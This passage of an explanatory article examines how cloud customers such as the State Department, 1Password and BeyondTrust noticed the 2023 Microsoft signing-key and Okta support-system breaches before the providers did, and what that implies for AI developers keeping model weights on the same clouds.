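# When cloud customers detect a provider's breach first, and what that means for AI model weights

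## What counts as a customer finding the provider's breach first

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software that another company owns and runs. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the best known of the very large services, called hyperscale clouds. Many companies and government departments keep their email, records and login systems on them. The provider, the company that runs the service, controls the machines and collects far more data about what happens on them than any one customer receives, so one would expect it to notice an intruder first.

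In 2023 a hacking group linked to China used a secret stolen from Microsoft to read US government email, and the State Department noticed before Microsoft did. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts, faulted Microsoft in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) for failing to detect the loss on its own and "relying instead on a customer" to point out the anomalies. AI developers have reason to care about such cases because they keep their trained models on the same few clouds. "The customer found it first" can mean several things, some much less surprising than others.

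### What a customer can see that a provider may miss

A cloud provider runs one shared service and gives each customer a tenant, a separate area that other customers cannot enter. The State Department's mailboxes, for example, are in its own tenant in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

The service also keeps an audit log, a record of who did what and when, and the customer can read some or all of it. One log in Exchange Online, MailItemsAccessed, tracks access to mailboxes. A customer can use a few months of these records to work out a baseline, the normal pattern of activity, and alert rules can then compare new events with it. State's security staff did this by listing the applications that accessed the department's mailboxes and writing rules that raised an alert when one departed from its usual behaviour.

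If an unfamiliar program uses a valid login to open an official's mailbox at three in the morning, the provider sees one more valid login among those of all its tenants. The customer may know that the official was asleep, or that nobody in the office uses that program. The provider can also compute a baseline for each tenant, but it does not know why a pattern changed. The customer may have bought new software or sent half a department abroad. The customer can ask its staff, and it usually has to, because an alert proves little by itself. State Department staff investigated the decisive alerts even though the rule that produced them had raised false alarms before and the activity could have passed for normal, as the Cyber Safety Review Board noted.

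The intruder's login can look valid because online services use session tokens to remember who has logged in. After a user types a password, the identity system issues a token, a piece of data that proves the user has already logged in, and it generally works for anyone who steals it. Microsoft says that in 2021 the same hacking group captured an employee's token and replayed it to enter Microsoft's corporate network as that employee.

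The identity system uses a signing key to mark its tokens as genuine. A thief who has the key can make tokens instead of stealing them. In 2023, the intruders used a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to forge tokens that the email service accepted. Software that checks only the signature cannot tell a forged token from a genuine one.

A provider can check more than a token's signature. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that Google relies as far as it can on tokens that it records in a database when it issues them, so a forged token has no matching entry. The board also concluded that Microsoft could probably have stopped or caught the intrusion itself if it had set up alerts for tokens that did not fit its own way of generating them. A provider can also see across tenants, which no customer can, and in this case only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. The customer does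 have an advantage, but it covers only one tenant and exists only if the customer gets a useful log and somebody there reads it.

### Whose systems the intruder entered

In a provider compromise, an intruder gains access to systems or secrets that the provider itself manages. In a customer-account compromise, the intruder enters a customer's account with that customer's stolen credentials, and the provider's systems stay intact. Cloud contracts divide duties along roughly the same line. In *Data protection*, a documentation page for its AI service, AWS takes responsibility for the infrastructure that runs its cloud and leaves customers responsible for controlling their content and for the security settings of the services they use. AWS also advises customers to protect their account credentials and turn on logging.

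If a thief logs in with a customer's password and the customer notices first, the provider's security has not failed in the way the Microsoft case suggests, though one may still ask whether the provider should have required more than a password. The 2024 thefts from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data for other businesses, were compromises of customer accounts, and investigators did not find a breach of Snowflake's own systems. These thefts should not be counted with the Microsoft case as evidence that customers find providers' breaches.

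During an attack, the two types can be hard to tell apart, since either may appear as a valid login followed by odd behaviour. Microsoft at first wrongly assumed that the group had got into State's accounts through compromised devices or stolen credentials. It took ten days from State's report to discover that someone was signing tokens with Microsoft's key.

A customer therefore rarely finds the provider's breach itself. The State Department found strange activity in its own mailboxes, but the cause lay in an identity system that only Microsoft could examine, and Microsoft found it there. The claim that a customer discovered a provider's breach is defensible if it means that the customer was the first to notice activity that the provider or another investigator later traced to the provider's systems or secrets. Noticing that activity is still a considerable achievement and may start the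 investigation, but it leaves the provider with work that nobody else can do.

### Five times, and two claims that sound alike

To compare one breach with another, it helps to fix five moments:

- The first malicious act is the earliest step of the intrusion that investigators can trace. It is often a "no later than" date, because logs expire. Microsoft published 15 May 2023 as the start of the email intrusion, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the real start may have been earlier, since the standard practice was to retain logs for only 30 days.
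- First detection is the moment when any party notices activity that later proves to be part of the breach. That party need not understand what it has seen.
- The report to the provider is the moment when a customer, or some other outsider, tells the provider about it. If the provider notices by itself, there may be no such report.
- Provider confirmation comes when the provider establishes that its own systems or secrets were involved. It need not know how the intruder got hold of them: nine months after it learned of the intrusion, Microsoft still could not explain the theft of its key.
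- End of access is the moment when the intruder can no longer get in by the route in question.

The time between the first malicious act and the first detection is how long the intruder worked unnoticed, or at least a lower bound on it. The time between the report and the confirmation is a rough measure of how long the provider needed to understand its own part in the breach. A slow confirmation may reflect a hard technical problem, missing logs or a reluctance to look, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which.

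The five moments do not always come in the order above. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's timeline, Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on 24 June 2023 and worked out on 26 and 27 June that the intruders had been using it to forge tokens, so access ended before confirmation. A late confirmation therefore does not prove that the intruders still had access at that point. Even when access ended early, much may have been lost, because exfiltration, the copying of data out of the place where it is held, may have finished long before.

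A customer that says "we noticed before the provider knew" is comparing its own detection with the provider's earliest detection. The claim "we noticed before the provider told us" instead uses the day the provider's warning arrived, a day that is not among the five. This second claim is far easier to satisfy, since a provider may know of an intrusion for days or weeks while it works out whom to warn. In the 2023 breach of Okta, which handles logins for other businesses, its customer Cloudflare noticed the attack before Okta had told it, but not before Okta knew.

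"Knew" also needs care. A provider may have an unexplained alert or a customer's complaint on file well before it confirms anything. The fair comparison is between the times when each party first detected the malicious activity, because comparing the customer's first suspicion with the provider's final confirmation would favor the customer too much. If the provider's staff had already noticed part of the activity, the customer was not first, even if the provider did not yet understand what the activity meant.

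Whether a customer found the breach first also depends on which customer is meant. The 2023 intrusion reached 22 organisations. The State Department detected it before Microsoft did, but the Commerce Department learned of it from Microsoft on 23 June, a week after State had raised the alarm. State's detection is weak evidence of what the other customers would have noticed.

### Where AI model weights sit

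Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training them is very expensive, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable machines without the developer's permission, even after the intruder's way in has been closed. Developers now list this kind of theft among the risks they disclose to investors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that hackers, among them state-sponsored groups and insiders, could gain access to its proprietary data, including information about its models. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* (2026), the same filing describes the company's reliance on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the chip firm Broadcom for computing infrastructure as a source of potential vulnerabilities.

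Weights reach a hyperscale cloud in two main ways. In the first, a developer rents machines and runs the model itself. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, and called AWS its primary training and cloud provider. This puts the developer in much the same position as the State Department. It operates the software, while the provider runs the underlying infrastructure. It knows which of its employees and programs have a reason to access the weights, and it can in principle build a baseline of normal access from whatever logs the provider supplies. The announcement does not describe who administers the machines or what Anthropic can see of Amazon's own access to them, which is the detail that would matter most after a provider compromise.

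In the other arrangement, the developer hands its model to the cloud company, which serves the model to its own customers. One example is GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, which AWS offers through Amazon Bedrock, a service with many developers' models. According to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), the model became generally available there on 8 September 2026 and runs on Bedrock's own inference engine, the software that produces the model's answers.

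The developer sees very little of what happens after it delivers a model to Bedrock. For each developer, AWS keeps a "Model Deployment Account" in each region, which the Bedrock team owns and runs. Bedrock copies the developer's inference and training software into those accounts. AWS refers to "a model" and "software" and does not mention weights by name, but a model cannot run without them. The developer has no access to the accounts, to Bedrock's logs, or to customers' prompts and the model's replies. AWS's *Data retention* specifies that under the Bedrock setting that permits human review of what customers type, AWS does the reviewing and the developer takes no part.

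When a developer is in this position, AWS is the only party well placed to notice someone copying the weights from an account inside AWS. The developer has no audit log from which to build a baseline. The businesses that call the model on Bedrock have logs, but these cover their own use of it, and there is no obvious reason they would record the copying.

Anthropic offers Claude under both arrangements through AWS. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* explains that Anthropic operates the Claude Platform on AWS, while Claude on Amazon Bedrock stays within AWS's boundary. In its advice to start-ups, AWS treats who operates the systems that run the model as the most basic difference between the options.

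Product names don't reliably show where the model physically runs. Anthropic warns in its technical documentation, *Claude Platform on AWS*, that data sent to the platform may not stay in AWS and that requests may go to Anthropic's "primary cloud". Yet Anthropic elsewhere names Amazon as its primary cloud provider. "Outside the AWS boundary" therefore describes who operates the service, which may still run on Amazon's chips.

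A developer can also have its models on several clouds at once. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models, for years tied largely to Microsoft Azure, reached Amazon's cloud in April 2026, a day after OpenAI and Microsoft announced revised terms. Each additional cloud that holds the weights is another provider whose compromise could expose them, and the developer may have good logs from only some of those providers and none from others.

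## A government inquiry: the State Department and Microsoft's stolen signing key

Unlike most breaches of a cloud provider, the 2023 theft of US government email led to an inquiry that could question both the provider and its customers. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to 20 organisations, including the State Department, the Commerce Department, Microsoft and several of Microsoft's rivals in cloud computing. Microsoft gave briefings and written answers from November 2023 onwards, so the board could compare the company's public statements with what it said in private, and the two differed on one important point.

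Microsoft first called the intruders Storm-0558 and renamed them Antique Typhoon in August 2024. In *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023), Microsoft's analysts judged with moderate confidence that the group works from China, and showed that it was active mostly on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. China time. According to the board, the group has been active since about 2000. Google linked at least one entity tied to the group to two earlier attacks. The first was Operation Aurora, a hacking campaign that hit Google and dozens of other companies in 2009. The second was the 2011 theft of secrets from the security firm RSA, whose devices produced login codes for tens of millions of people. The Aurora hackers wanted to know which engineers worked on account logins and how companies managed the keys behind them, so Microsoft had reason to expect an attack on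 its signing keys.

### How a consumer key opened government mailboxes

Microsoft runs two identity systems. One handles consumer accounts for services such as Outlook.com. The other, then called Azure Active Directory and now Entra, handles company and government accounts. Each signs tokens with its own keys, so a key from the consumer system should not give access to a government mailbox.

A signing key has a private half and a public half. The identity system keeps the private half secret and uses it to sign tokens, and Microsoft publishes the public half so that its services can check the signatures. The 2016 key that Storm-0558 stole belonged to the consumer identity system.

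Microsoft had planned to retire this key in March 2021. But its consumer system, designed more than 20 years ago, had no automatic way to replace keys. Staff replaced them by hand, infrequently, and stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to the manual procedure. The board found that Microsoft had no alert to warn the responsible teams when an active key was getting old. Microsoft's systems were no longer supposed to sign anything new with the 2016 key, but its services still accepted signatures made with it.

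On its own, the key gave access only to consumer mail. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the access to enterprise mail to a missing check. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing the public keys of its consumer and enterprise systems at one shared address, because customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account. Any service that took keys from that address also had to check that the key belonged to the system responsible for the user. Microsoft documented this requirement but did not build the check into the software library it offered for validating tokens. When the mail system's developers switched to the shared address in 2022, they assumed the library checked everything and added no check of their own, so a token signed with a consumer key could then open an enterprise mailbox.

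Microsoft does not know when the group found this out. It suspects trial and error.

The intrusion itself then went roughly like this, on Microsoft's analysis of the group's techniques:

1. The group wrote a token in the name of the person whose mail it wanted and signed it with the stolen key.
2. It presented the token to Outlook Web Access, the version of Outlook that runs in a browser, and the service accepted it.
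3. It then called a Microsoft programming interface that issues tokens for Exchange Online. A second flaw allowed the group to hand in one token from this interface and receive a fresh one, so it could keep renewing its access.
4. With these tokens, its scripts listed mail folders and downloaded messages and attachments.

From the third step on, the group used tokens that Microsoft's own service had issued. It needed neither a password nor malware on the victim's computer. It also sometimes connected through servers near its targets, probably to blend in with their normal traffic.

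Customers could have done little to prevent this. In *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency for civilian cyber defence, listed ways to secure a cloud tenant but warned that none of them would stop an intruder who held a stolen consumer key.

### What State's analysts saw

State could see the intrusion because it paid for a log of mailbox access. When a licensed user, or an intruder posing as one, opens items in a mailbox, Exchange Online creates a MailItemsAccessed entry that identifies the application. It does this for any program and any kind of connection. In 2023 customers could get this log only through a premium auditing product, which State had as part of Microsoft's G5 licence for government agencies.

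The department's security operations centre, the team that watches its networks, built its baseline of applications from this log. Staff called one of the resulting alert rules "Big Yellow Taxi". An alert showed them the application's ID, some details about it and the mailbox concerned. The team had three years of experience with unusual mailbox access and routinely wrote custom rules like this.

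According to CISA and the FBI, in mid-June 2023 the team noticed log entries from an application that did not normally open mailboxes at State. The board dates the first anomalies to 15 June and the Big Yellow Taxi alerts to 16 June, though one passage gives 16 June as the date of detection. Microsoft doesn't dispute that State detected the intrusion first. When it disclosed the intrusion on 11 July, Microsoft (2023) acknowledged that its investigation had begun with information from a customer on 16 June.

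State's staff had seen false alarms from this rule before and rated the event as moderate, but they contacted Microsoft the same day, a Friday, and kept working through the holiday weekend. By Monday 19 June they had established that someone had got into six accounts. They had also noticed that the accounts' owners were all preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. An application ID could not have shown them this connection, which was a useful clue to who might be reading the mail. State had some help nearby, since CISA staff were already in the department on a routine search for intruders.

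On 21 June, the State Department told the FBI that the group had accessed its mailboxes between 13 and 20 June. If those dates are right, State noticed the first anomalies within about two days. By then the campaign was a month old, counting from Microsoft's published start date of 15 May, and no other victim had discovered it. But the 13 June date was an early estimate, and the equivalent date for the Commerce Department later moved back by 15 days.

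The board's most useful finding may be that the log alone would not have been enough. MailItemsAccessed produces a huge number of entries, and the board heard that few organisations analysed them in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. A customer with the same licence but nobody to write the rule would have had a record of the theft without knowing it. Without the licence, a customer would not have had this log at all, and CISA and the FBI knew of no other audit log that would have exposed the activity.

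CISA also tested whether the group could have read the mail without leaving MailItemsAccessed entries. CISA could not forge tokens without the stolen key, so it generated its own in Outlook Web Access and used them to imitate how the group had extracted email. Later examination of the group's tools confirmed that the imitation was accurate apart from the forgery. CISA concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving the entries when reading mail this way. That is good evidence for this method, but it does not cover a thief who reaches mail by another path inside the provider.

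CISA imitated the behaviour in a test tenant, and when it later described the work to Microsoft, Microsoft replied that it had already seen it. By that point, Microsoft could detect the behaviour in someone else's tenant. It also had a much clearer signal than State had. No Microsoft system signs enterprise tokens with a consumer key, so every such token was suspect, and Microsoft called the wrong key an obvious indicator of the group's activity. State, by contrast, had to decide whether an unfamiliar application was worth investigating over a weekend.

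### Ten days on the wrong theory

Microsoft's incident response team began investigating State's report on 16 June and recognised Storm-0558 from the servers the group was using. The team at first wrongly suspected that malware on customers' devices was stealing genuine tokens. This was a reasonable guess, because the group had shown an interest in stealing and replaying tokens since at least August 2021.

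The theory failed when the analysts compared the intruders' credentials with Microsoft's logs. Exchange Online normally derives such credentials from a token issued by the enterprise identity system, but the analysts could find no matching tokens. They then suspected that someone had stolen an enterprise signing key, but further work showed that the key came from the consumer system. State could not have made this comparison itself, because it had no record of the tokens that Microsoft issued.

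Following Microsoft's initial, mistaken advice, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suspected that the group was stealing tokens from devices, particularly iPhones and iPads. It spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, but they produced no leads.

The theft did not stop when State detected it. The board reports that State found access to six more of its accounts between 21 and 24 June, and later to one more. This probably means the group was still opening new mailboxes a week after State noticed it, though those could instead be the dates when State discovered the access. State could not shut the group out, because only Microsoft could make the forged tokens stop working.

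Microsoft recognised the forgery on 26 June, and its staff worked through the night. The next day the company gave the incident its highest urgency level, which brought in senior leadership and the board of directors.

The date on which the group lost access is less certain. The board's date for the invalidation of the key, 24 June, sits oddly two days before that recognition. The board cites an anonymised source and Microsoft's technical post of July 2023 for it. But the post, in its current form, does not mention 24 June. Microsoft dates its fixes as follows:

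- On 26 June, Outlook Web Access stopped accepting the tokens that the group had been using to renew its access.
- On 27 June, Microsoft blocked all tokens signed with the stolen key in Outlook Web Access.
- On 29 June, it finished replacing the key, and revoked every other consumer signing key that had been valid at the time.
- On 3 July, it blocked use of the key for the affected consumer accounts, so that tokens already issued would no longer work.

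Microsoft may have disabled the key on 24 June as a precaution while some services kept accepting tokens using stored data, which the board says Microsoft cleared by 27 June. Neither the board nor Microsoft gives this explanation, however, and an error in one of the dates is just as possible. The group lost its access before Microsoft understood the attack if the board's dates are right, but kept some access until the day after if Microsoft's are. In both accounts, State detected the breach first, and the group soon turned to phishing to get back into the mailboxes, which Microsoft took as a sign that the forged tokens had stopped working.

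### Who lost mail, and who could check

The group accessed the mail of the 22 organisations (Microsoft's first public figure was about 25) and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, US ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, and Don Bacon, a congressman on the House Armed Services Committee. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. A Senate staffer who had attended a briefing by State Department officials told Reuters that these emails came from 10 accounts, according to *Chinese hackers stole 60,000 emails from US State Department in Microsoft hack* (Dissent, 2023). The board's counts add up to 13 accounts. The difference may be mailboxes that the group opened without taking anything, but no source reconciles the figures.

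The group could have reached far more accounts than these. With the key and the missing check, it could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world, and the security firm Wiz concluded that the key could have worked on many other kinds of application too. Microsoft believes that the group limited itself, weighing the information it wanted against the risk of detection. If so, it nearly avoided detection, because only 22 organisations had a chance to notice the intrusion and most of them had no suitable log.

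The Commerce Department was one of them. When Microsoft first warned the department, it dated the theft to 21 June, but audit logs it supplied later showed that the first access was on 6 June. Commerce asked for the relevant logs to make its own assessment. Microsoft switched on the premium logging, but this recorded only new activity. Microsoft had not collected the detailed entries for the earlier weeks because Commerce did not have the licence then.

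Microsoft also told Commerce that some of its information came from logs its internal teams use to watch attackers, and Commerce asked for those logs too. Commerce received parts of its own audit logs and a list of internet addresses to search for, and the board found that the gaps prevented a complete assessment. The NCSC also had difficulty verifying what Microsoft said about earlier activity, because the British victims had no premium logs. Microsoft first listed three affected British accounts, but that list later proved incomplete.

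So the log mattered even to customers who had no chance of detecting the breach first. Commerce could have used past entries to check Microsoft's dates and work out what it had lost, but it didn't have them and had to rely on Microsoft, whose key the group had stolen.

Telling the individual victims was also difficult. Microsoft notified people by text message, email and pop-up, and some of them took the warnings for spam. Congressman Bacon received an email prompting him to change his password and thought it looked fraudulent. He changed the password without using the link, and learned only a month later, from the FBI, that someone had broken into his account. When the FBI realised that some victims didn't know, it set out to contact every account owner it had identified. At first, Microsoft could not legally tell government agencies which of their employees had had personal mail stolen,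 and it suggested that the government obtain a warrant for the names.

The board recommended a warning modeled on the "amber alert" that US authorities send to phones when a child goes missing. A victim's phone would display it as a system message, which is harder to mistake for phishing than an email. The board also wanted providers to verify that victims of serious incidents had received their warning, and to put victims in touch with the relevant authorities and with one another.

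### The theft that Microsoft could not explain

Only Microsoft could have investigated how the key got out, and it did not find the answer. It drew up 46 hypotheses and assigned teams to them. One was that the group had a quantum computer able to break the cryptography, and another was that an insider had stolen the key when Microsoft created it.

In a post on 6 September 2023, Microsoft gave its account of how the key was stolen. It said the consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and left a crash dump, a snapshot of the crashed program. Such snapshots should not contain keys, but a timing error allowed the key into this one. Staff, unaware of this, moved the snapshot from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network. Storm-0558 then took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft had not kept its logs long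 enough to have a record of the theft, but it called this sequence "the most probable mechanism" and declared the technical investigation concluded.

It is still true that the group compromised an engineer's account in 2021. The engineer came from Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020, and Microsoft believes the group had already broken into the engineer's device before the purchase. Once Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, the group could get into Microsoft's network, where it searched for information about identity systems and the management of Azure. Microsoft thinks this intrusion was probably connected to the later one, mainly because it knows of no other intrusion by Storm-0558 into its network, but it has no direct evidence.

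Microsoft never found a crash dump that contained the key. It realised soon after publication that its post was wrong and told the board so in November 2023, but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. The correction kept a vaguer version of the theory as the "leading hypothesis", that the key had left the secure environment through some operational error and the group had then found it using the engineer's account. The policy site Lawfare judged that the crash-dump theory had dropped from "most probable" to "theoretically possible". The board similarly reported that Microsoft had come to regard the crash dump as no more likely than its other theories.

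Microsoft told the board that the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, and it had the better argument. A provider that does not know how a thief took its key cannot be sure that it has closed the way in, and it is still unclear whether the group took other keys. For six months, customers judged their own risk believing that Microsoft had found and fixed the cause. State's alerts exposed the use of the key in 2023, but they could not show how it was stolen because the theft had left no trace in any customer's log.

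### What the board asked for, and what changed

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It found that ordinary measures would have stopped or limited the intrusion. Regular key replacement, or an alert for old keys, would have left the thieves with a key that no longer worked. The missing check would have confined them to consumer mail.

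Several of its recommendations concern logs. It wanted providers to stop charging extra for security logs. It proposed a minimum standard under which every access to a customer's business data, *including access by the provider itself*, would produce a log entry that the customer can read for free. These entries would be stored for at least six months by default. It also asked that FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, strengthen its requirements along the same lines.

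The board asked for far more from the providers' own records. It said providers should log all access to signing keys and to the systems that hold them, analyse those logs continuously, and keep them for as long as the key is in use plus at least two years. It suggested keeping some valuable logs for ten years or more. Microsoft's missing evidence from 2021 is the obvious reason. A stolen key can be useful for years, so logs that expire after a few weeks or months are little help by the time someone notices the theft.

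Microsoft changed its policy on charging for detailed logs before the board reported, and the board listed it among the providers that had charged for them "until recently". In July 2023, about a week after disclosing the intrusion, Microsoft announced that customers with standard licences would also receive detailed records of email access, and that it would raise their default storage period from 90 to 180 days. The new period roughly matches the board's six months for this kind of data, but is much shorter than the rule for US federal agencies, which must keep Microsoft audit logs for twelve months in active storage and another eighteen in an archive. To keep logs beyond the default period, a customer has to set a longer retention policy or copy them elsewhere.

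Wider access to logs still leaves customers with the harder work of analysing them. In their July 2023 advisory, CISA and the FBI urged organisations to confirm that logging was on, even where it should be on by default, to put the logs where security staff could search them, and to learn what normal activity looked like. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook on using the logs that Microsoft had opened up. State had essentially been doing this before the intrusion. An organisation that now receives MailItemsAccessed for free still needs someone to build a baseline of normal activity and follow up alerts that are probably false.

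### How far one inquiry can be trusted

The board had access to both Microsoft and the State Department, so it could establish facts that neither account would have settled alone. It would have repeated the crash-dump story if it had relied on Microsoft's public posts, and it could not have explained why the tokens worked if it had heard only from State. It could also compare Microsoft's first date for the Commerce intrusion with the later one, and describe a test by CISA that did not depend on Microsoft's word. The evidence that State detected the breach before Microsoft is as strong as evidence of this kind is likely to be.

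Other findings are harder to check. Many of the board's footnotes contain only the word "Anonymized", including those for the anomalies of 15 June and for the claim that few victims, if any, had bought the same licence as State. The board gives no source for its finding that few organisations analysed the log in detail, except that it "heard" this. These claims are plausible and fit the experience of Commerce and the British victims, but a reader cannot tell who made them or how many organisations the sources had in mind. The board's description of better practice at Google, Amazon and Oracle cites its meetings with those companies, which compete with Microsoft.

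The larger limit is that this is a single case, not chosen at random, so it shows that a well-equipped customer can detect a provider's breach first but not that customers usually do. The inquiry took place because State noticed the intrusion. If State had not written its rule, the group might have read mail for much longer, and there might have been no customer detection to study. We also can't tell from the inquiry how many other provider compromises went unnoticed by customers with good logs, or how many a provider caught before any customer did.

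The case also involves only one provider's login system. Amazon told the board that its cloud does not rely on tokens that work for whoever holds them, and that it signs each request so that the signature authorises only that one action. Oracle gives each customer a separate pair of keys. An intruder would have to attack those systems differently and would leave different traces, if any, in the customer's log.

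## The companies' own accounts: Okta's support system in 2023

Most of the evidence on the 2023 breach of Okta comes from the companies involved. Okta and three of its customers each published a dated account of the same few weeks, so readers can compare them. The accounts agree on most dates, but each leaves something out.

Okta has more than 18,000 customers, whose employees log in to Okta once and can then open their company's applications. The administrators of each customer's Okta tenant decide who may log in and how. An intruder who takes over an administrator's session can try to add accounts and change the login rules for the whole company.

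### From a saved password to an administrator's session

The intruder began in the system where customers file support cases. To reproduce a customer's problem, Okta's support staff often ask for a HAR (HTTP Archive) file, which records the traffic between a browser and a website. These files can contain session tokens. The person who reports the problem often administers the customer's Okta tenant, so an intruder who opens the file may find a token that gives control of that tenant.

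*Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), by Okta's chief security officer, traces the break-in to a work laptop on which an employee had signed in to Chrome with a personal Google profile. The employee's Google account held the saved username and password for a service account (one used by software rather than a person) that could view and update customers' support cases. Okta thinks the intruder most likely got the password by breaking into the employee's Google account or a personal device.

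With the password, the intruder could open files that customers had attached to their support cases. By Okta's count, the intruder accessed files from 134 customers, less than 1% of the total, between 28 September and 17 October 2023. The intruder used tokens from some of the HAR files to take over sessions at five of these customers.

Although it began with an ordinary stolen password, this was a provider compromise, because both the password and the system it opened were Okta's. Okta stressed that the support system is separate from its login service, which kept running normally. The separation gave limited protection, however, because the support system held working tokens for the login service. Those tokens were genuine, so a database check like Google's, which catches forged tokens, would have passed every stolen one.

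Okta's explanation centres on one employee, but the journalist Dan Goodin, quoted in KrebsOnSecurity (2023), held Okta's senior staff responsible. He argued that they should have limited the internet addresses from which the service account could log in, changed its credentials regularly, and prevented the use of personal accounts on work machines. Okta later took the last of these steps by blocking personal Google profiles in Chrome on its laptops.

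### What the customers noticed

Okta's timeline and the customers' own posts give this picture of the five customers whose sessions the intruder took over:

| Customer | First sign | Customer's report to Okta | Okta's confirmation or warning to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | 29 September: an email about an administrator report that nobody there had requested | 29 September | 20 October |
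| BeyondTrust | 2 October: a session from Malaysia with no login before it | 2 October | 19 October |
| Third customer (unnamed) | Not public | 12 October | Not public |
| Fourth customer (unnamed) | Not public | None in Okta's timeline | 18 October |
| Cloudflare | 18 October: an attack that used a token from a support ticket | Before Okta's warning, exact time not public | 19 October |

1Password, which makes a password manager, had the simplest of these detections. According to 1Password's *Security Incident report* (2023), a member of its IT team made a HAR file at the request of Okta's support staff. In the early hours of 29 September, someone used the session in which the file was made to enter 1Password's Okta tenant. The intruder tried to open the IT worker's dashboard, which Okta blocked, and then altered and activated a connection that would let people log in to Okta through Google.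 The intruder then requested a list of administrators, which triggered an automatic email to the IT worker. The worker knew they had not asked for the list and alerted the security team.

1Password detected the intrusion because someone read an automatic email, whereas the State Department had needed a premium log and a custom alert rule to detect its own. The intruder could probably have avoided detection by not requesting the list, since some of its other actions, such as viewing groups of users, left no entries in the log that 1Password could see. On 2 October the intruder came back to use the Google connection, but 1Password had removed it.

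BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling powerful accounts, had set stricter rules in its Okta tenant than the defaults. BeyondTrust (2023) reports that one of its administrators uploaded a HAR file on 2 October to help Okta with an unrelated fault. Within 30 minutes, a session in the administrator's name appeared from an address in Malaysia linked to services that hide a user's location. The log contained no earlier login from there. A stolen token tends to leave this trace because the thief takes over an existing session without logging in.

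BeyondTrust let administrators open Okta's control panel only from devices that BeyondTrust managed, so the intruder couldn't open it. But the rule didn't cover Okta's API, which also accepted the stolen token. The intruder used the API to create an account called "svc_network_backup", a name similar to those of BeyondTrust's existing service accounts. BeyondTrust's staff disabled the account before the intruder could use it.

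Four of the five customers noticed something themselves, and three of those four reported it before Okta had found the intruder. That is a far better rate than in the Microsoft case, where one of 22 organisations noticed first. The difference is probably partly because Okta's intruder tried to change settings and create accounts, whereas Storm-0558 quietly read mail. The customers were also unusual, since the three that identified themselves all sell security products.

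These figures leave out the other 129 customers. The intruder opened their files but didn't take over their sessions, so nothing unusual happened in their tenants for them to notice. Even the customers that raised the alarm had seen only the use of a token, not the theft of the file, which took place in a system whose logs they could read only if Okta supplied them.

### How BeyondTrust traced the attack to Okta

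BeyondTrust's staff first suspected that the breach was in their own systems. They isolated every system and account connected with the administrator and examined them for signs of an intruder, but found none. Attackers often steal tokens by luring someone to a fake login page that passes their details to the real one and keeps the token that comes back. That would have failed here because the administrator logged in with FIDO2, which works only with the genuine website.

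The search found the HAR file, which contained the token. BeyondTrust's administrators make such files only in exceptional circumstances. They had sent this one to Okta, and the attack had followed within half an hour. By 3 October BeyondTrust had concluded that Okta's support system was probably compromised, and it asked the support staff to bring in Okta's security team.

This was good reasoning, though not proof. A search that finds no malware may have missed it, and a thief with access to the administrator's laptop could also have taken the token. The timing makes the conclusion persuasive, because an intruder on the laptop would have had little reason to wait for the upload.

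1Password investigated the same possibilities and reached the wrong conclusion. Its staff made a new HAR file and used the tokens in it to reproduce the attack, which showed that such a file contained everything the intruder needed. They considered whether someone had intercepted the original file when the employee uploaded it over hotel Wi-Fi, but rejected the idea because the connection was encrypted. A scan of the employee's laptop with the free version of Malwarebytes found nothing. Yet in its report of 19 October, nearly three weeks after the attack, 1Password still named malware or some other compromise of the laptop as its leading theory.

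1Password kept to this theory because Okta's logs seemed to rule out a breach at Okta, showing that the support engineer had opened the file only after the attack. 1Password sensibly tested whether the logs recorded downloads by downloading the file from the support case, and the download appeared. But the intruder had reached the files by a different route, which produced different log entries, so the test led 1Password to trust logs that did not show the theft.

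BeyondTrust also tested the logs it got from Okta, but with the opposite result. It asked for records of access to its support data on 11 October and received them two days later. Marc Maiffret, BeyondTrust's chief technology officer, said in TechTarget's *Okta customer support system breached via stolen credentials* that some requests his staff knew they had made were missing. BeyondTrust concluded that the logs were incomplete and pressed Okta for more. It also set up a decoy Okta environment, or honeypot, to attract the intruder, but Okta confirmed the breach before BeyondTrust needed the results.

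Both companies had a stolen token, a HAR file and a set of logs from Okta. The timing gave BeyondTrust stronger evidence, but which log entries each company checked was partly chance. A customer that has to use a provider's own logs to judge whether the provider was breached can take every reasonable step and still be wrongly reassured.

### Fourteen days of searching for the wrong event

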